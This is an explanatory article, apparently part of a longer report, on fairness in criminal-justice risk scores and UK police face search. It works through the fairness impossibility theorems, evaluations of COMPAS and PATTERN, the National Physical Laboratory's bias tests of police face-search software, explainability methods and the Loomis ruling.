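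Researchers call these two standards predictive parity and equalised odds. Predictive parity requires flagged people in each group to have the outcome equally often. Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. A third standard, demographic parity, requires the score to flag the same share of each group, whatever the base rates. COMPAS came close to predictive parity but was far from the other two.

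### Why the standards conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 that simple arithmetic connects the measures each side preferred. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the score flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

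$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This is true of any method of flagging people, including a judge's unaided guess. Suppose the PPV is 60% and the false negative rate is 40% in both groups.

| | Higher base rate | Lower base rate |
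|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

An agency could instead require a false positive rate of 25% in both groups and keep the false negative rate at 40%. The score would then wrongly flag 125 people in the first group and 175 in the second. The flag would be correct for 71% of the people flagged in the first group and 51% in the second, so a judge could not interpret it the same way for both.

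The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the disparity in Broward County came from the base rates. If both groups had had the whole sample's PPV (61%) and false negative rate (37%), the false positive rates would have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points. The actual gap was 21 points.

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved a related theorem in 2016. It applies to the scores themselves, so moving the threshold cannot avoid it. They considered three conditions:

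- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect, with everyone scored 0 or 1 and every score correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only when the data are close to one of these two cases.

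The main result has a short proof. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{x}{1-y}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, but the right side differs whenever the base rates differ. The equation can then hold for both groups only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction.

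The invented probation score from the first section shows the conflict. It was perfectly calibrated for 100 clients with a base rate of 30%. Suppose it is also perfectly calibrated for a second group of 100 clients, of whom 40 have a score of 10%, 30 have a score of 20%, and 10 each have scores of 30%, 40% and 50%. Their base rate is 22%. Among clients without a rearrest, the average score is 27% in the first group and 20% in the second. With the threshold at 40%, 45% of flagged clients in both groups are rearrested, but the false positive rate is 31% in the first group and 14% in the second. The rates differ because the first group has more people with high scores, not because anyone treated the groups differently.

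### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not fix the size of the disparity, and better prediction reduces it. With a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%, base rates of 50% and 30% would give false positive rates of 20% and 9%. The gap falls from 23 points to 11 because a better score makes fewer mistakes that could fall unequally on the two groups.

The theorems also don't establish whether the base rates are true. An auditor normally takes them from arrest records, which suffer from label bias. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 people offend in each of two groups, and that police record half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second. A score that flags 200 offenders and 140 non-offenders in each group treats the groups identically by every standard, but it appears to treat them differently when measured against the police records.

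| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who offended | 59% | 59% |
| Flagged people with an offence on record | 29% | 15% |
| False positive rate, actual offending | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, police records | 28% | 31% |

Police watch the first group more closely than the second, so more of its crime is recorded. An auditor who had only the records would conclude that the score was too harsh on the second group. Adjusting the score so that a flag predicted recorded crime equally well in both groups would mean treating the first group as more dangerous than it is.

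Northpointe may still have been right about Broward County, because nobody knows how far arrests there differed from offending. Fogliato and colleagues' arrest rates for robbery and assault suggest that the direction of the difference can also vary by offence. ProPublica's error rates depend on the same records, so someone rated higher risk who reoffended without getting caught counts as a false positive.

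Even with perfect records, deciding which errors matter more would be a moral choice. If a flag can keep someone in jail, the false positive rate measures how often people who would not have reoffended face that harm, and by that measure COMPAS put Black defendants at a disadvantage. If a flag brings drug treatment or help with housing, the harm is in not being flagged. By the same figures, COMPAS would then have put white defendants at a disadvantage, because it did not flag 48% of the ones who reoffended. One score may be used for both purposes, so it could be unfair to different groups in different offices.

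The false positive rate also has a weakness as a measure of unfairness, because it can fall without a group being better off. If police arrested another 500 people from the group in which the score wrongly flagged 200 out of 500, and these people posed almost no risk and were not flagged, the rate would fall from 40% to 20%. The same 200 people would still have the wrong rating, and 500 more would have been arrested needlessly. Even so, the 200 people have a complaint whatever the rate is, and predictive parity does not address it.

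### Corrections before, during and after training

Developers can change a score to meet whichever standard they choose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention altering the data before training or adding a constraint to the training. Developers can also leave the trained model unchanged and change how the agency uses its output.

One way to alter the data is to give some cases more weight than others. In the invented town where police rearrest 40% of minority clients and 20% of majority clients, the developers can count each rearrested minority client as 0.75 of a person and each rearrested majority client as 1.5. To keep each group's size unchanged, they count minority clients who were not rearrested as 1.17 each and majority clients who were not rearrested as 0.875 each. Both groups then have a base rate of 30%. Neighbourhood and income predicted rearrest only because they were correlated with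 ethnicity, so they no longer predict rearrest in the weighted data, and every client scores 30%.

If the original difference came entirely from closer policing of the minority, it is right to score the groups alike. If the difference came from behaviour, the new scores are 10 points too low for the minority and 10 points too high for the majority.

For a correction during training, the developers change what the computer tries to minimise:

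$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{difference between groups}$$

The difference between groups could be in flag rates or in error rates, depending on the fairness standard. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, training allows more prediction error in exchange for a smaller difference. The developers choose both λ and the difference to penalise, so they make the moral choice when they configure the software.

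The simplest correction after training is to use a different threshold for each group. In the two groups of 100 probation clients, raising the first group's threshold from 40% to 50% lowers its false positive rate from 31% to 14%, the same as in the second group. This removes the flag from 20 people, 8 of whom police later rearrested. Clients with a score of 40% now get different treatment depending on their group, which many legal systems regard as direct discrimination if the groups are ethnic. The false negative rates still differ, at 67% and 59%.

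Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% would also narrow the gap in false positive rates, but by wrongly flagging 7 more people. An agency cannot tell from equal rates alone whether it has helped one group or harmed the other.

### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

Corrections like these usually make a model less accurate when an auditor tests it against arrest records. Some researchers say this loss harms the public, because crime rises when a court releases more people by mistake. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that if arrests are biased against Black people, a model that predicts arrests less well may predict crime just as well or better. The reasoning is sound and resembles Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' point about label bias. It is harder to judge whether the article's experiments support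 it.

The researchers used the COMPAS data released by ProPublica, which contain 60,789 scores, about three for each assessment. They first compared Black people with similar people of other ethnicities by weighting the data, by matching pairs of people, and with a causal forest, a version of the random forest designed to estimate the effect of one variable. Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method.

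Cofone and Khern-am-nuai next trained a logistic regression to imitate COMPAS's ratings. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the original ratings, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They conclude that common models amplify the bias in their data.

Both results are weaker than they look. The article says its comparison accounts for criminal history, but its list of variables includes no measure of past arrests or convictions. COMPAS scores depend heavily on a person's record, so differences in recorded history could partly explain the 12% to 19%, and the analysis can't isolate an effect of race.

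The second result comes from a model trained to copy COMPAS rather than to predict rearrest. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no ratings also normally amplifies differences between groups to some extent. In the invented town, minority clients were twice as likely as majority clients to be rearrested, but the model with both proxies flagged them 19 times as often. Such amplification still affects people, and an agency can reduce it by showing judges the probabilities instead of two categories.

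To test the trade-offs of making predictions fairer, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained several models on reweighted and relabelled data and picked one that came close to demographic parity. They then compared its predictions with ProPublica's rearrest data, after dealing with the error Barenstein had found. Their results cover 1,244 people. The article's error tables treat a low-risk rating as the "positive" result, so the rates below are recalculated with a high-risk rating as positive, which is the usual convention.

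| | Black people, standard model | Black people, parity model | Others, standard model | Others, parity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
| Rated high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| False positive rate | 18% | 1% | 6% | 0.2% |
| False negative rate | 41% | 95% | 69% | 96% |

The parity model treats the groups alike by rating almost everyone low risk. It is correct for 66% of the people, compared with 65% for a rule that rates everyone low risk. Courts might reasonably prefer to flag very few people, but they could do that without a model.

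Cofone and Khern-am-nuai regard the 190 extra missed rearrests, 143 among Black people and 47 among others, as a correction for biased arrests. For the change not to reduce safety, nearly all of these people would have to be innocent or to have committed offences too minor to matter. Bias against Black people cannot explain the 47 among others. Some of the offences probably were minor, since the label covers far more than violence, and the researchers argue that violence is what courts should care about. ProPublica had also recorded rearrests for violent crime, so the researchers could have tested the models against those.

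A second experiment, which used equalised odds as the constraint, supports their argument better. Accuracy against the rearrest records fell only from 77% to 76%. The false positive rate fell from 27% to 8% for Black people and from 10% to 3% for others. But the model was trained to equalise its errors in copying COMPAS, not in predicting rearrest, so its error rates against actual rearrests remained unequal. Overall, it wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more who were later rearrested. Raising the threshold has much the same effect, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a flag does.

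The article also cites Emily Black and colleagues, who argue in their work on "model multiplicity" that a prediction problem almost always has several models of about equal accuracy, some of which produce smaller disparities than others. A developer who never looks for these models can't know that accuracy required the disparity. Chouldechova's formula still limits what the search can achieve, but it is no reason to accept the first accurate model found.

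### PATTERN in American federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US government to use a risk assessment system in federal prisons and to test it every year for accuracy and for racial and ethnic neutrality. The system, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points to rate prisoners as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of rehabilitation programmes or other approved activities. Those who stay at minimum or low risk can earn another 5 days, so a wrong score can delay someone's release.

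Anyone can see how the points are assigned. A man under 26 gets 35 points towards his general reoffending score for his age, and a conviction for a violent offence adds 5. The total of 40 puts him at the bottom of the medium-risk category, before any deductions for education or completed programmes. A man over 60 gets no points for his age, so he can be rated low risk even with a long record worth 32 points. Age and criminal record both differ between ethnic groups. Among the men in the latest study, 29% of white prisoners were over 50, compared with 12% of Black prisoners.

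The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. The general score predicts whether someone will be rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years, excluding arrests for most traffic offences. The AUC for men was 0.775, higher than most of the figures for other tools. The table gives the results for men, counting those rated medium or high risk as flagged.

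| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| Reoffending compared with white men with the same score | – | 6.6 points lower | 4.3 points lower | 12.5 points higher | 9.3 points lower |

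PATTERN's false positive rates resemble those for COMPAS, so it too fails ProPublica's standard. It also fails the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. In Broward County, a COMPAS flag meant roughly the same recorded risk for Black and white defendants, but in federal prisons, Black men reoffended less often than white men with the same PATTERN score. If a PATTERN flag had been right as often for Black men as for white men, with Black men's base rate and false negative rate unchanged, the false positive rate for Black men would have been 31% instead of 41%.

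Base rates explain the results for women even less well. Black women reoffended less often than white women (27% compared with 34%), which should tend to give them a lower false positive rate, but their rate was higher, at 13% compared with 11%. That difference is small enough to be chance, whereas the overestimate of Black women's risk is too large to be chance. At the same score, Black women's recorded reoffending was 7.9 percentage points lower than white women's. The gap was 6.9 points among people released a year earlier.

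PATTERN's separate score for violence errs in the other direction for Black men. Their rate of new arrests for violence was 4.9 percentage points higher than that of white men with the same score. Lowering every Black prisoner's points would therefore make the general score more accurate but the violence score less accurate, and a prisoner needs a low enough rating on both to earn the extra credit.

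The National Institute of Justice calls the unequal predictions its leading concern and notes that a tool cannot satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ. The theorems limit what the Institute can do about the false positive rates, but a score can still be calibrated for every group, and PATTERN does not meet that standard.

Earlier changes to PATTERN did not make the same score mean the same risk in different ethnic groups. The first annual review, in January 2021, found errors in how the tool scored and coded its items. The Justice Department rebuilt it, but the new version was neither better nor worse in this respect. In 2022 the attorney general changed the cut-offs between categories, which reduced racial differences in who was flagged but could not change the risk that a given score represented in each group. Separate formulas for each ethnic group, like those PATTERN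 already has for men and women, could do that, but they would treat prisoners differently because of their ethnicity and would raise the scores of Native American men.

The government now hopes to predict reconviction instead of rearrest. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons started working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the data, but the review could give no date for when they would be ready. The change still has to be tested to see whether it makes the scores more equal.

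Everyone in the review left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so researchers calculated their scores afterwards. The next review was due to include the first prisoners whose scores could have affected their release. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*, the official list of these reviews, still showed the August 2024 report as the latest on PATTERN.

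## Why does police face search misidentify some groups more often?

Police use face search to try to identify unknown people. Researchers can count its errors by testing it on photographs of volunteers whose identities they know, so they don't need the unreliable arrest records used to test risk scores, which estimate what a known person will do. Such tests found that the software British police use to search custody photographs made far more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people.

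### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Face search software finds the face in a picture and converts it into a list of numbers, often several hundred. In modern systems, a neural network does the conversion. Developers train it on many photographs of many people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

To run a search, the system converts the new picture, called the probe, into a list of numbers and compares it with the stored list for every face in a database. Each comparison gives a similarity score. The system ranks the stored faces by score and shows an officer those above a threshold. If the three best scores are 0.86, 0.81 and 0.74, the officer sees two faces at a threshold of 0.80, one at 0.85 and none at 0.90.

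British police forces search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, using images from sources such as CCTV, phones, doorbell cameras and social media, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system.

### How one threshold produces unequal errors

If a network's training photographs include few Black women, it gets little practice at telling them apart and may give two of them similar lists of numbers. Blur and bad lighting can add to the problem by removing details that distinguish people, and a camera set for light skin can leave darker faces underexposed.

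A small difference in typical similarity scores can cause a large difference in error rates. Suppose the person in the probe photo is not in the database, so any match is false. Suppose also that the most similar stranger scores 0.60 on average for one group and 0.68 for another, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08.

| Threshold | False matches, first group | False matches, second group | Ratio |
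|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10.6% | 40.1% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 |
| 0.90 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 34 |

Raising the threshold lowers the error rate for both groups but increases the ratio between their rates. A threshold of 0.88 for the second group would give it the same error rate as the first group has at 0.80. But to apply separate thresholds, the system would have to guess the ethnicity of an unknown person.

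### What the National Physical Laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the police software for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) covers version 5.5 of a program made by the company Cognitec.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to search about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. The custody photographs showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. The database also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, and did not in 3,914.

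The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return anyone above the threshold when the person is not in the database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It was much less reliable at returning nobody when the person was absent.

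| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, white | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| False positives, Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| False positives, Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| False positives, white women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| False positives, Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| False positives, Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
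| Right person found, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, most of the false positives for Black volunteers came from searches for women. The false positive rate was also lower for people aged 42 and over (0.1%) than for younger groups (between 2.2% and 5.2%). At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found the right person in only 87% of searches for Black volunteers, compared with 91% for white volunteers and 98% for Asian volunteers.

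Journalists reported that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That is correct at a match threshold of 0.80. At 0.70 the ratio is about five, although the gap in percentage points is much wider than at 0.80. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise, though the gap is too large to be chance. The laboratory gives the white rate as 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%, as one would expect if a single white volunteer accounted for all the false matches in that group.

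The laboratory measured the gap but did not explain it, so unbalanced training photographs are only a plausible cause. The software was also old. Version 5.5 dates from 2020, and Cognitec had since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### What the rates mean for a real search

The share of matches that are wrong depends partly on how often the wanted person is in the database, so a false positive rate of 9.9% does not mean that 9.9% of matches are wrong. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, and 600 of the women are in the database. The software finds about 596 of them and returns only strangers in about 40 of the other 400 searches, so about 6% of the searches with a result are misleading. If only 100 of the women are in the database, the software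 finds about 99 and returns only strangers in about 89 of the other 900 searches, so the share is about 47%.

Police cannot assume that the laboratory's rates apply to their own searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and included no CCTV stills. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so each probe is compared with many more strangers who might resemble the person in it. Its ethnic mix is probably different too. If the mix is similar to that in the arrest figures the laboratory cites, the database holds about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. False positive rates in police searches are therefore probably higher for everyone, and the gap between groups could be quite different.

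A false match harms someone in the database, not the person in the probe image. The person harmed looks similar and is usually of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if the searches reflected the make-up of arrests. Asian and Black people would account for 18% of the searches but, at a threshold of 0.70, for 56% of the wrong people ranked first, partly because two-thirds of the photographs in the test database showed Asian or Black people.

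The laboratory also concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. South Wales Police officers, for example, can photograph someone in the street and search for them immediately, and a false match then harms the person photographed. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, covers 271 such scans in 2025. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there. Even software with equal error rates would therefore expose them to more false matches relative to their share of the population.

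### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police leaders knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

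Neither percentage measures how many of the potential matches were correct. If the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90 and police images were as good as the volunteers' photographs, the software would find 92% of the people it was looking for, down from 99%. Since only 14% of searches produced any match at the higher setting, no more than about 15% of searches could have been for someone in the database. Police would have lost the right person in about 1% of searches, and nearly all the other lost leads would have been false.

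But police images are often much worse. A blurred still of the right person might score 0.82, so the higher threshold probably removed some good leads too. The council could have checked a sample of the lost matches to see how many were correct. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

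The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold was in use, but the Home Office says that at the police setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office says the same results show that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

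The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in the week before the results came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. In a joint APCC statement, representatives of the elected commissioners who oversee local forces called the bias "concerning" and "in-built".

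The Home Office replied that it had acted on the findings. It had bought a new algorithm, and police had reissued their training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used face search. Its main defence was that trained people review every potential match and that no decision rests on the algorithm alone.

### The replacement algorithm

The new algorithm comes from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it with the same volunteers and a database of the same size. The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Its scores use a different scale. The right person never scored below 3,981 and a stranger never scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those numbers gave no errors for any group.

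Group differences appeared outside that range but were smaller than before. The table compares the two algorithms at settings where they had similar overall false match rates.

| | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Right person found | 99.0% | 100% |

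At this setting, Idemia's remaining differences between groups could be due to chance. With a very strict threshold of 7,727, Idemia found 97% of Asian, 95% of white and 93% of Black volunteers.

This is strong evidence that the new algorithm is better, but it could still make errors in police work. A blurred image of the right person could score below 3,981, and among 19 million photographs a stranger could easily score above 3,051. The safe range could then shrink or disappear. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the department will monitor the service and police can consider changing the settings nationally. Police could therefore again choose a lower threshold to get more leads.

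The Home Office planned to try the Idemia algorithm in police work in early 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should become operational that year. But the inspectorate's November 2026 report still described an algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were using the old software during at least part of the inspection. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned a possible match. If that percentage is comparable with the earlier ones, forces had not gone back to the stricter threshold.

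Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Parliament's research office, POST, found that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026. Essex Police had paused its deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

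No single law governs these uses. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government promised a law that would create an independent oversight body. As of 17 November 2026, the bill had not reached Parliament. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked whether the new body would have enough resources and who would judge whether a particular technology was acceptable.

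### From a false match to a wrongful arrest

A false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if people act on it. On the Police National Database, a trained operator first compares the probe image with the faces the software returns. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and is supposed to seek other evidence, such as where the person was at the time. Police rules treat the match as intelligence (a lead to investigate), not as evidence. Even a correct match may lead to the arrest of an innocent person, because someone on a shop's CCTV may only have been shopping.

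Visual checks are weaker protection than they may seem, because a false candidate is one of the most similar faces among millions and may look very much like the person the operator is trying to identify. A second officer faces the same difficulty, particularly if he knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match. Evidence that does not depend on the face, such as phone records or fingerprints, is a much better check.

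The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 shows how the checks can fail. A search using a poor image from a shop's security video returned his old driving licence photograph. Police put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams. The line-up repeated the software's comparison between the video and a man who resembled the thief, so it was not a second piece of evidence. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

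By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, is suing the Metropolitan Police over a false match by live cameras in London. Officers did not arrest him, but he says they detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

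The inspectorate's findings cast doubt on the Home Office's defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), also based on the Guardian's reporting, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, is the search of stored images). Some acted without looking for enough other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces, which made the results less reliable.

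The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained that police were not logging their use of face search, so people could become suspects without knowing why. Poor logs would also weaken the evidence that there have been no wrongful arrests, because a force that does not record a search cannot connect it to an arrest.

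## Why is it often impossible to check how a score was reached?

Four obstacles can prevent someone from checking a risk score, and each needs its own remedy. Records may be missing (as with face search), the model may be too complex for a person to follow, the vendor may treat the formula as a trade secret, or the agency may have no staff who can test the tool.

### The same client in a points table and in a forest

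The invented probation formula from the first section can be written as a points table. Dividing each weight by 0.05 gives whole numbers, and the 40% threshold becomes 36 points. The client who was under 25, with a pending charge and an earlier conviction, scores as follows.

| Fact | Points available | This client |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Pending charge | 11 | 11 |
| Earlier conviction | 9 | 9 |
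| Missed hearing in the past two years | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 36 |

He is barely in the high-risk category. If a court has already dismissed the pending charge, his lawyer can subtract 11 points and show that the total should be 25, which corresponds to a probability of 28%.

Now suppose the service uses a random forest with 500 decision trees and 30 input variables. One tree checks whether the client is under 23, then whether police arrested him in the past nine months, then how many earlier arrests he has. Another starts with his age at first conviction. Each tree ends in a yes or no vote on whether he will be rearrested, and 205 yes votes out of 500 give him a score of 41%. If each path has ten questions, his lawyer has 5,000 answers to follow. Without the pending charge, the client takes a different path through some of the trees and reaches new questions. Perhaps 60 votes change from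 yes to no and 15 from no to yes, which lowers his score to 32%.

Nobody could work out the charge's effect by reading the trees, but anyone with the program could find it in seconds by running it again without the charge. The lawyer still could not explain why dropping a charge counted against the client in 15 trees. Only a model short enough to read removes this obstacle completely, and Durham's HART was far too long for that.

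### Explanations added afterwards

Some developers keep the complex model and use a second program to explain its scores. One common method creates thousands of slightly altered copies of the client's data, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Another, based on Shapley values from game theory, adds the client's facts one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each fact with its average effect on the score. Both methods produce a short list that looks like a points table.

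The list may not match what the model does. Suppose a model gives a client a score of 40% if he has both a pending charge and an earlier conviction, and 20% if he has only one of them or neither. Adding the charge first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the score by 20 points, so its average effect is 10 points. The conviction's average effect is also 10 points. A client who reads this list will expect his score to fall to 30% if the court dismisses the charge, but the model would give him 20%.

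An explanation can also attribute a score to the wrong input. ProPublica's regression worked like an explanation of COMPAS's ratings and gave race a substantial weight. Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that the regression modeled COMPAS's use of age incorrectly, so the weight on race may not describe how the tool works.

Explanations can hide discrimination too. In 2020 the computer scientist Dylan Slack and his colleagues used the COMPAS data to build a model that classified real people by race alone. The model could detect the artificial cases that explanation programs create and classified those by a harmless variable, so the explanations tended to name that variable. Comparing the model's outputs for real Black and white defendants would have revealed the discrimination. Explanation programs can help developers find mistakes, but they are a poor basis for telling a defendant why he got his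 score.

### Does accuracy require a complex model?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has long argued that courts can have a model that is both accurate and readable. In 2017 she and her colleagues published a method that searches for short lists of rules. On the Broward County data, it found one that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no rearrest.

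Faults are easy to see in a list this short. This one flags every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and a judge who thinks this is unfair can ignore the flag.

Brookings describes an even simpler checklist by Jongbin Jung and colleagues, which uses only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates. Judges in the jurisdiction they studied released between roughly 50% and almost 90% of defendants. In a simulation, the checklist would have detained 30% fewer people than the judges did, without a rise in missed court dates or new offences, though this result depends on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released. Jung and colleagues also reported that the checklist did about as well as a more complex model, a random forest that used all the available information.

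Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, found mixed results, so a complex model may sometimes have an advantage. An agency can test whether it does on the agency's own data by training a points table and a forest on the same old cases and comparing them on newer ones. If the forest's AUC is 0.71 and the table's is 0.70, the forest ranks one more pair of people in every hundred correctly. The agency then has to decide whether that gain is worth giving up a score that defendants can check.

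Face search is different because no short list of rules can compare photographs as well as a neural network. But the National Physical Laboratory could find the software's faults by testing it, without reading the network. Nobody can test a risk score as reliably, so being able to read its formula matters more.

### The trade secret in the Loomis case

COMPAS is probably a regression formula, so secrecy has been a bigger obstacle to checking it than complexity. The best-known legal challenge reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report that gave the judge these scores included a warning that they were not intended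 to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the court's use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not check whether the score was accurate because Northpointe kept its formula secret, that the score described a group although he had a right to an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his gender into account.

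The court unanimously upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could use other facts to argue that the score was wrong. He and the judge also had the same copy of the assessment, so the judge had not relied on a document hidden from him.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry four warnings:

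- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- Agencies must constantly monitor and adjust such tools as populations change.

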